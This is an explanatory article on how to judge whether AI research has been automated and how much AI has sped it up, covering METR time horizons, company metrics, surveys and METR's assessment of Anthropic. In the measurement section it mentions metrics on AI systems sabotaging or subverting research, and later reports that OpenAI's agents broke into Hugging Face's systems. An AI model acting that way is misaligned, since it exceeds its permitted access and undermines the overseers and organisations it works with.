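Human involvement is harder to dismiss when people set research priorities than when they only approve work. Clark describes an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher gave a team of AI agents a direction for research on a safety problem. The agents then worked on their own and beat a method that Anthropic had designed. But choosing a promising direction is often the hardest part of research. On a strict reading of "no-human-involved", one sentence of guidance is enough to mean the research wasn't automated, while on a loose reading it could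 count as automated even if a person chose every project.

Programming has already had something like the case of the 2020 tasks. Programmers once wrote the machine's instructions by hand. Compilers, which translate code into those instructions, took over almost all of that work, and people moved on to writing larger programs. By the standards of 1950, a computer already does most of a programmer's job. Google's automation level doesn't specify a date for "the work", so it most naturally means whatever its teams do at the time of the assessment, and the threshold rises each time people find new tasks. Karnofsky's older definition avoids this by counting only the tasks that people did in 2016. With a fixed list, the case of the 2020 tasks would clearly count as automation, though thousands of researchers might still be as busy as ever.

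It is unclear whether this case would count as a superhuman AI researcher, because some of the new tasks may exist only because of AI. If people now spend their days checking the work of AI agents, a team without AI would have nothing to check. The company's choice would depend on how badly the agents performed without supervision.

A company could also have a capable system and decide not to use it. This could happen under Google's rules, which treat automating AI research as a high-risk internal use. A model that has reached a critical level can't be used that way until the relevant Google body accepts the remaining risk, so a model could reach the automation level months before it automated anything. AI research would then count as automated under the capability thresholds but not under the acceleration level. If companies deliberately slow down before a superhuman AI researcher exists,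 the condition of the forecast by Lifland and colleagues no longer holds, and a judge should set the forecast aside. If a company builds such a researcher but doesn't use it, the forecast has come true.

Secrecy makes it hard for a human judge to confirm that AI research has been automated, even when the definition is precise enough for the clairvoyant in Metaculus's guidelines to answer. Google's rules would not guarantee a public announcement. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments. Forecasters can avoid the problem by asking whether a company will publicly report the event. FutureSearch does this when it gives a chance of about 31% that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, will report crossing one of its research thresholds before the end of 2027. That question is easy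 to settle, but the answer would be no if Google crossed the threshold without reporting it. Someone who cares about the event itself should allow the question to be settled later, so that evidence from 2030 can still show what a company had in 2027.

Limited computing power could keep research slow even if AI did all of it. Suppose people spend four weeks thinking and coding, then wait six weeks for their experiments to run. If AI did the four weeks' work instantly, the cycle would shrink from ten weeks to six, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But if people already did their share while earlier experiments ran, the cycle would already take only six weeks, and AI would save no time. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law, and Clark expects the same thing to happen as AI spreads through the economy.

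Google's automation level could still be met in that case, although the AI researchers would also need computing power and might cost more than people if chips were scarce. It is less clear whether an AI team would be a better choice than a human one. When both can run only a limited number of experiments, the AI team is better only if it chooses better experiments or learns more from them. OpenAI's "Critical" level is met if the AI is a superhuman research scientist, even though the speed condition fails.

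The opposite case, in which progress doubles while people still do essential work, is no longer hypothetical. Lifland and colleagues report an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate in late 2026, mostly because of AI. Most people would call a doubling substantial, but it doesn't show that AI can do research without people. It also falls well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level. The capability thresholds are needed to judge whether AI has become dangerous to leave in charge of its own development, but the speed of progress matters more for estimating how long governments have to react.

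For a bet, the version of Clark's prediction that Axios printed may work best, with a few additions. The bet could be on whether a frontier model has trained a successor that beats it on agreed tests, with no human decisions after the first instruction. The answer is no if people have to approve anything along the way or do new tasks that AI cannot, if the system is not used, or if progress doubles under human direction. The answer is yes if AI does everything, even at the old speed. This version has the white-Christmas problem again, because a company could hand over all of its research to AI but keep one manager to approve the final training run, and anyone who had bet that AI research would be automated would lose.

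## Which measurements show how much AI research is done by AI?

AI may be doing much of the work of AI research long before any model builds its own successor, so someone judging a forecast would want to know what share of that work AI does. Company records and outside tests can help, but most of them measure something slightly different.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, nine of which bear on how much AI research is done by AI. Four others concern human oversight: how often a company's safeguards catch an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research, how often models misbehave in tests, how many defects turn up in AI-made work, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. The remaining metric measures progress by tracking the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score.

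| Metric | What it records | Who could collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | Scores of AI systems working alone | Companies and outside testers | Test tasks are tidier than research, and models may have seen the answers in training |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Differences in performance on the same tasks | Companies or outside researchers, at some expense | Results depend on who takes part and which tasks they get |
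| Staff surveys | How much researchers use AI and how much time they think it saves | Companies | People misjudge their own speed |
| Surveys on high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a large training run | Companies | Staff may understate AI's part, and a bad decision counts as much as a good one |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, experiments or checking AI output | Companies, with tracking software | Software misses thinking done away from a screen |
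| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies; outsiders, roughly, from sites such as LinkedIn | Staff numbers also follow funding and strategy |
| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Companies; outsiders, roughly, from spending | The split also follows efficiency and customer demand |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Companies | It also rises with larger training runs or dearer chips |
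| Permissions | What AI systems may do without human approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the rules |

Chan and colleagues think tests, staff surveys and the capital share are the easiest of these measurements to collect. A survey of high-stakes decisions is harder, because a company must first choose which decisions to include, and the answers would reveal its strategy. The researchers suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for such figures, perhaps as industry totals.

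The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the same problem in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of the workshop, sorts indicators into general measures of AI capability, benchmarks for AI research in particular, and signs of automation inside companies. Seven of the nine metrics above are signs from inside companies, and outsiders get that information almost entirely from what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases".

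They also doubt that better data would end the argument. Some people at the workshop expected rapid automation and others expected a plateau, and the two camps made different assumptions about how AI research works, so both could see the same figures and keep their views. For example, someone who agrees with Clark that progress is mostly engineering would be impressed to learn that AI writes nearly all of a company's code, but someone who thinks progress depends on choosing the right experiments would not.

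Toner and colleagues describe this division as one between two jobs. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret surprising results, design benchmarks and decide which ideas deserve computing power. In 2025, AI seemed to help most with the engineering. A measure of AI's share of engineering alone could therefore approach 100% while the scientists were doing as much as ever.

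### Tests of AI working alone

The best-known test result is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has about 30 staff. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it is funded mainly by private philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but not money, from the companies whose models it tests.

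As METR explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long each task would take a human expert. They then run an AI agent on the tasks and fit a logistic curve, which links the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human working time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

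The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first measurements for the model, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Those two points make *b* about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about two minutes or less. That is a long extrapolation, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on the choice of a 50% success rate.

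The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this objection repeatedly. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that a 50% success threshold doesn't measure reliability and that the tasks cover only software. Reliability matters less when someone can recognise failures. If five attempts each had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, and a programmer with a good automatic check could keep a successful attempt and discard the rest. A research director choosing between five plausible research plans has no such check.

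The horizons also became harder to measure as models improved, because METR ran short of tasks that the best models could not do. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later there were still too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real. In March 2026, a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle for the rest of the year to write suitable new software tasks fast enough to keep up with the models.

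A more basic complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work, which harder tasks of the same kind would not have fixed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task requires dealing with other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from among its peers. If those people were all slow by the same factor, every time horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would be unaffected. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem for measuring how much research AI does, because the difference between tests and real research may change as companies train their models on things that a computer can score.

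METR found a sign of that difference when it ran an agent on a few real software tasks. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

Companies can avoid some of the artificiality by measuring what agents do in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

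In October, OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on real tasks of a few hours, although METR's 50% horizon for the best models had reached about 16 hours in the spring. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He seems right about the overstatement, but it is less certain that the gap is growing. Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, so the success rate may stay the same even when agents have improved a great deal.

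### The November 2026 update

METR published new tests on 20 November 2026 that respond to several of these criticisms. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined the costs of publicly available models and their limits in judgment, as well as the trend. They added tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer than the original ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, the researchers found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

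For one of the judgment tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, the kind of work METR does itself. Its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation task bears directly on the automation of AI research, since designing benchmarks is one of the scientists' tasks on CSET's list. Every model scores zero on it, so it can't rank today's models, but METR would notice the first time a model designed an evaluation that its staff wanted to use. The result is only the opinion of one organisation's staff. It would be easier to interpret if we also knew what share of human researchers' proposals the same staff would call useful, which is unlikely to be 100%. The philosophy task is less closely related to AI research, and a model could be poor at it but good at choosing experiments.

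A plausible reason for the pattern is that companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results on open-ended tasks, though he thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

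By contrast, agents can do far more than a day's work on clearly specified coding tasks. METR's *研究*, the Chinese edition of its research page, lists an April 2026 study in which agents did some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line program.

An agent could do all the engineering for a research paper and still reach a result that the researchers who asked for the paper would reject. A measure of code written or experiments run would show this work as fully automated.

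Cost matters too, because a company may not use an agent that can do the research but costs more than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent produces more improvement for the same money. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on an entry that people had already optimised heavily. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%.

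The estimate of human cost is very uncertain because it depends on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses. The contest also covers only one problem, with a score that a computer can check. The method is still useful because it includes the cost of running experiments and gives partial credit, whereas a time horizon counts each attempt as a pass or a failure.

### Trials of people working with AI

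Most researchers use AI as a tool, so tests of AI working alone miss much of its effect. An alternative is to compare people's work with and without AI. METR did this in 2025 with experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, even though they believed it was making them faster.

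The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 in one setting and is now mostly of historical interest. But the programmers were experts judging familiar work, and they got even the direction of the effect wrong. That mistake is still relevant because companies often rely on what their staff say about their own speed.

METR then began a second study of programmers' productivity, but had to redesign it in February 2026 because wider use of AI was affecting which people and tasks it could include. Some programmers held back work that they expected AI to speed up, presumably because METR might have told them to do it without AI. Suppose AI makes half of a programmer's tasks three times as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast. If she withholds the first half, the researchers will find a speed-up of only 1.1 times. Programmers were also running several agents at once, which made it hard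 to tell how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes alternatives it has explored, including estimating the time saved by automatically analysing transcripts of agents at work.

This problem will get worse as AI becomes more useful, because fewer good researchers will agree to work without it. One solution is to compare a new model with an older one. *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of METR's research notes, describes a pilot from November 2026 in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make a training script run faster. Everyone had AI and did the same task, so nobody had a reason to hold work back. However, such a trial can show only how much better the newer model is, so estimating the total effect of AI still requires an estimate of what the older one added.

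Surveys are cheaper and produce much larger estimates. In May 2026, METR reported on a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI tools had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. The workers expected the effect to grow, but METR gave reasons to doubt that it was as large as they reported. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees claimed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

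OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate falls within the range of METR's survey, but it assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size. The trade was also hypothetical, which makes it easier to offer a large share of the staff.

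Chan and colleagues point out that surveys can be wrong in either direction. People may overrate a new tool because it is exciting, then underrate it later because they have got used to it. Once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of that task as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Trials and surveys may disagree partly because they measure different kinds of uplift. In May 2026, METR distinguished uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. It showed that these can differ greatly when AI changes what people choose to work on, which METR calls task substitution.

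Suppose a researcher used to run four experiments in a 40-hour week, at ten hours each. She never made interactive charts of the results, because each would have taken 20 hours. AI cuts an experiment to eight hours and a chart to one, and she now runs four experiments and makes eight charts in the same 40 hours. She thinks a chart is worth a fifth as much as an experiment.

- Her uplift on old tasks is 1.25 times, because an experiment takes eight hours instead of ten.
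- Her uplift on new tasks is 5 times, because this week's work would have taken 200 hours without AI.
- Her uplift in value is 1.4 times, because she used to produce the equivalent of four experiments and now produces the equivalent of 5.6.

If she chooses her work sensibly, the uplift in value will normally fall between the other two. She could have used AI to do more of her old work, so she must gain at least that much. Counting the charts at 20 hours each overstates her gain, because she had good reason not to make them before she had AI.

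A trial using the tasks people were doing before AI would find an uplift of 1.25, while a survey on how long this week's work would have taken without AI would find 5. Both would be correct, but the larger number is a particularly misleading measure of whether AI is doing the research, because it includes 160 hours' worth of chart-making that nobody would have paid a person to do. Uplift in value is closer to what matters, but the researcher has to estimate it herself, and in real research the value of an experiment may not be clear for years.

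### What companies can count

Company records don't depend on people's estimates of their own speed, but they still need interpreting. If software showed researchers spending less time writing code and more time directing AI agents and checking their output, Chan and colleagues would take that as strong evidence of automation. But researchers' time can also shift when a company changes its priorities. OpenAI reports that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because it hired more people and partly because others moved to safety work. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The increase reflects OpenAI's worry about safety and is little evidence of how much AI could do.

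Headcount is even harder to interpret, because a company may hire more researchers as AI does more of the work. While some tasks still require people, AI can make each person more valuable. Similarly, early railways needed horses to carry goods to and from stations, so the disappearance of horses would have been a very late sign of the spread of railways. A fall in the number of researchers could be good evidence of automation if funding were steady, but a rise is hardly evidence against it.

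Computing power might be a better early sign. If AI is taking over research, a company should use more of its computing power to run AI agents for its own staff. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing this internal use with use by customers, since both will rise if the company is simply growing. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. The median had risen by 62% in a month, but agents are unlikely to have done 62% more useful research, since a long failed attempt costs as much as a long successful one.

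The capital share, which is the cost of computing power for research divided by all research spending, would show a similar trend in a company's accounts. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to 89%, even if the same people are doing the same work. To rule out this explanation for a rise, a judge would need to know how much computing power went to training and how much to running agents.

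Measuring permissions and high-stakes decisions comes closer to measuring the scientists' part of the work. A company already has to decide whether its agents may change important code or start a training run without asking, so it could publish a summary of the rules. A survey could then record what happened in practice. For example, the form that managers sign before a large training run could include questions about whether AI suggested the options or wrote a recommendation that people accepted unchanged. The answers would be subjective, but data on coding wouldn't provide this information.

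A company could also try to measure directly how much of its AI research is done by AI, by having an AI model read each project's records and judge whether a person or an AI system led it. The company could then track the share led by AI and see, for example, whether it rose from 1% to 25% in six months.

Rating errors probably wouldn't explain all of an increase that large, but the level measured in either period would be less reliable. A model might overrate the work of another version of itself, or miss a decision that people made in an unrecorded conversation. The company could test this by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's answers. Using the same model to rate both periods would also rule out an increase caused by a newer model rating more leniently.

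Even if the ratings are accurate, AI's share of research can rise without AI taking over any of the work people used to do. For example, people might lead 99 projects at the start and AI one. Six months later, people still lead 99, but AI leads 33, most of them small studies that nobody would previously have bothered with. AI's share is now 25%, although people are doing as much as before. The extra research may still be useful, but a fixed list of tasks, as in Karnofsky's older definition, would show how much AI had taken over.

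METR saw some of Anthropic's records while working inside the company from August to October 2026. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much further. Companies also have reasons to skew their own figures. Reporting that AI does a high share of research may impress investors, while Chan and colleagues worry that a company might report a low share to avoid government intervention. They suggest paying outside organisations to collect the data in the same way at every company.

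### What a given share means for speed

Suppose a company knew accurately that AI could do 80% of its research. By Amdahl's law, this share would again give only an upper limit on how much faster the research could go. If a project used to take 100 hours and AI does 80 of them instantly, people still need 20 hours, so the project goes at most five times as fast. If AI does 95 of the hours, people need five, and the limit is 20 times. In general, if AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − *p*).

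AI isn't instantaneous, of course. If it does its part ten times as fast as people did, the gain is much smaller:

| Share of the old work AI does | Speed-up if AI takes no time | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 1.8x |
| 80% | 5x | 3.6x |
| 95% | 20x | 6.9x |
| 99% | 100x | 9.2x |

The share in this table is a share of the hours the work took before AI, not of the code or of current projects. Code was never the whole job, and many current projects may exist only because of AI. People may also have new work to do. If checking 80 hours' worth of AI output takes a person ten hours, the project needs 30 hours of human time and the limit falls from 5x to 3.3x.

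The same arithmetic can be used to check large claims. For someone to do her old work 12 times as fast, AI would have to take over about 92% of it, even if AI needed no time at all. She would then finish an ordinary week's work from 2024 in one morning, which is hard to believe. The Anthropic employees who gave that answer may have been thinking of their new tasks, or of the few things that AI does best.

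The limit applies only while researchers keep the same mix of work, and they might find ways to need less of whatever AI can't do. For example, a scientist who used to choose one experiment with great care might let agents run fifty and look only at the best, which replaces some of her judgment with computing power. The gain in value could then exceed the limit for the old mix. But the gain could also fall well short of that limit if she has to wait for computing power.

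The share of research done by AI is least useful for judging speed when it is close to 100%. Raising the share from 50% to 80% raises the maximum speedup from 2x to 5x, while raising it from 95% to 99% raises the maximum from 20x to 100x. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly everything except one human task, such as setting the direction of research. Its metrics would show high automation without much acceleration. If AI then learned that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the automation metrics barely changed.

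Someone watching for that moment would learn more from a list of the tasks people still do, and the hours each takes, than from a company's total rising from 98% to 99%.

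## How can AI be shown to have sped up AI progress?

AI could do most of a company's research without making its models improve any faster, so a judge of speed has to measure the progress itself. The judge needs to check both that AI is improving faster than it did in some earlier period and that AI caused the change by doing research. The speed-up factor measures how much faster AI is improving. At 2x, a year brings as much improvement as two years used to. A company can also speed up its progress by buying more chips or hiring more people, so the AI-attributable speed-up may be much smaller than the total.

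### From test scores to a rate of progress

A single benchmark can't show the speed of progress for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and their scores stop rising. A capability index avoids this by combining many tests, from easy to very hard, into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how its researchers built a similar index from mathematics tests alone. They assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

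chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best match the results. This resembles METR's curve for time horizons, except that a question's difficulty depends on how well models do on it, and not on how long it takes a person. Because all the questions are on one scale, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they took few of the same tests.

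Under the formula, the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(*a*(*θ* − *b*)). One more point of ability therefore multiplies the odds on a given question by the same amount, whether the model is weak or strong. Epoch then rescaled the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150.

To calculate a speed-up factor, a researcher fits a straight line to the scores over time in each of two periods and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If a company's models gained 10 points a year until last October and have gained 19 a year since, the factor is 1.9. The units cancel, so the size of a point doesn't affect the result. However, the factor accurately measures the change in the rate of progress only if equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of progress.

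According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Measured in hours, even steady tenfold growth looks like acceleration, since a one-hour horizon would grow by 9 hours in the first year and 90 in the next. Researchers therefore usually plot the logarithm, which turns steady multiplication into a straight line. On that scale, going from threefold to tenfold is a speed-up of log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 times, whereas dividing ten by three would give 3.3. No experiment can establish which scale is the true one for capability, so every speed-up factor depends partly on a convention.

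### Faster than when?

The factor also depends on the earlier period, and AI progress had already changed pace before anyone claimed that AI was doing much of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a single straight line and several that bend upwards, and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

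On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from using one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for the rest. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, were better from the start and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted almost as well on any one measure, so Epoch could not give a precise rate.

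WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of work.

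The earlier acceleration came with new training methods and with giving models more computing power to answer each question, and it could have happened without AI doing any research. A judge who compares 2026 with 2023 would count this older change as well as any newer one. Multiplying Epoch's figure of two to three times by a later speed-up factor would also be wrong, because Epoch's data on reasoning models run into 2026 and may already include some of the newer speed-up.

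*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace of progress would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. The reasoning was that a company can multiply its spending on a new method very quickly only while the method is a small part of the budget. At least at Anthropic, progress seems to have sped up further instead.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

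The most detailed evidence of a newer speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers examined the company's internal data between 12 August and 29 October. They saw records of how Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power it uses for each part of the training. They also saw the company's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up the work, and they interviewed staff.

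METR had scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's benchmark index, for models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, labelled Models 2, 3 and 4 in the assessment, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

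News reports give ranges for two different estimates of the speed-up. The 1.9x estimate from AECI has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, according to Infobae. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. The second range is wider, as you would expect, because a confidence interval for a slope doesn't account for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing.

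This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no change in its rate before or after. A jump is hard to tell from a steeper slope when only a few models follow the change. The estimate also rose as Anthropic added models. Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x in September, in the system card (a technical report on a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR said its own figure was higher than 1.7x because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

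Anyone checking a speed-up factor that includes unreleased models should make sure that all the models have the same kind of date. Suppose a company usually releases a model three months after finishing it. If a researcher dates the old models by their release and the newest one by the end of its training, the last 12 months on the chart will contain 15 months of work, and progress will appear 1.25 times as fast even if nothing has changed.

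One of METR's doubts about its own estimate is that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Naam objects to benchmark charts on similar grounds, arguing that scores have risen much faster than AI's ability to do real work. If he is right, 1.9x could be accurate for progress on tests but too high for progress in general, though only if the gap between tests and real work has widened faster since October 2025 than it did before. If the gap had always grown at the same pace, it would affect both slopes, and much of the error would cancel.

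METR also thought the baseline might be wrong, because growth between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow. In that case, part of the speed-up would be a return to normal. This seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that progress across the industry sped up in 2024, but one company's models may have improved more slowly than the industry's best. METR thought its figure could instead be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds progress up further.

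According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected this result, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. This makes it less likely that the METR researchers' expectations biased the result. However, all their data came from one company, Anthropic, where progress may differ from progress elsewhere. For example, a company that catches up with its rivals by copying their methods would improve faster for a while even if the whole field did not.

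Readers can't check most of the case because Anthropic removed evidence. METR says that much of the evidence could mean several things, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

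Even if that reason is sincere, it could leave the public with little information. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the assessment "is missing too much". It also reports that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic when METR's access depends on the company's cooperation.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

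Even if the speed-up is real, METR had to address other possible causes to show that AI caused it. The obvious one was computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not responsible. Anthropic was using more training compute each year, but if the amount grew by the same multiple every year, it would add the same slope to the index before and after October 2025. Compute could make the line steeper only if its growth rate increased.

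Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train models. A company that sharply increased its budget for experiments might therefore progress faster without any help from AI. To work out fully how much each factor contributed, an analyst would need the growth rates of that budget, staff and data, as well as of training compute.

METR also considered other explanations for the speed-up. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it argued that a wave of hiring, a large amount of new data or a big breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted so long. This is a reasonable argument against anything that gives a single boost. For example, a better training method that makes every model 5 points stronger would raise the trend line once, and the slope would then return to what it had been.

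But some changes last longer. The arrival of reasoning models made the trend in test scores steeper for well over a year, even though AI didn't have to do the research. A similar advance in late 2025 could affect test scores in much the same way as automated research. METR saw how Anthropic trained its new models, so it may have had good evidence against this explanation, but the persistence of the speed-up is not enough to rule it out.

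METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and that AI's contribution grew over the year. It stressed that this number is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for it. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. In the terms of Karnofsky's forecast, this would mean that AI research has sped up without anything close to PASTA.

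Turning the 80% into an AI-attributable speed-up takes a little arithmetic, and there are two ways to do it.

- **By addition:** a speed-up of 1.9x means that progress is 0.9 faster than before. AI caused 80% of that, or 0.72, so AI alone would have given 1.72x.
- **By multiplication:** the causes multiply one another, so AI's factor and the factor for everything else must together make 1.9. AI's share is then 1.9^0.8, or 1.67x, and the rest is 1.9^0.2, or 1.14x.

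Addition and multiplication both give an AI-attributable speed-up that rounds to 1.7x, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures. If the total is 2x, METR's rounder number, addition gives 1.8x and multiplication gives 1.74x. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. With the same 80% share for AI, the interval for AECI gives a range of about 1.4x to 2.4x. If AI's share were only 50%, the central estimate would fall to about 1.4x.

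A speed-up of 1.7x surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November below 4%. They changed their forecasts a great deal in response. But the speed-up had seemed so unlikely that there is also reason to check the measurement, especially since most of the evidence for it is secret.

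### What researchers would have to be doing

One way to test the causal claim is to work out how much more productive AI must have made Anthropic's researchers and judge whether that is believable. Ajeya Cotra does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

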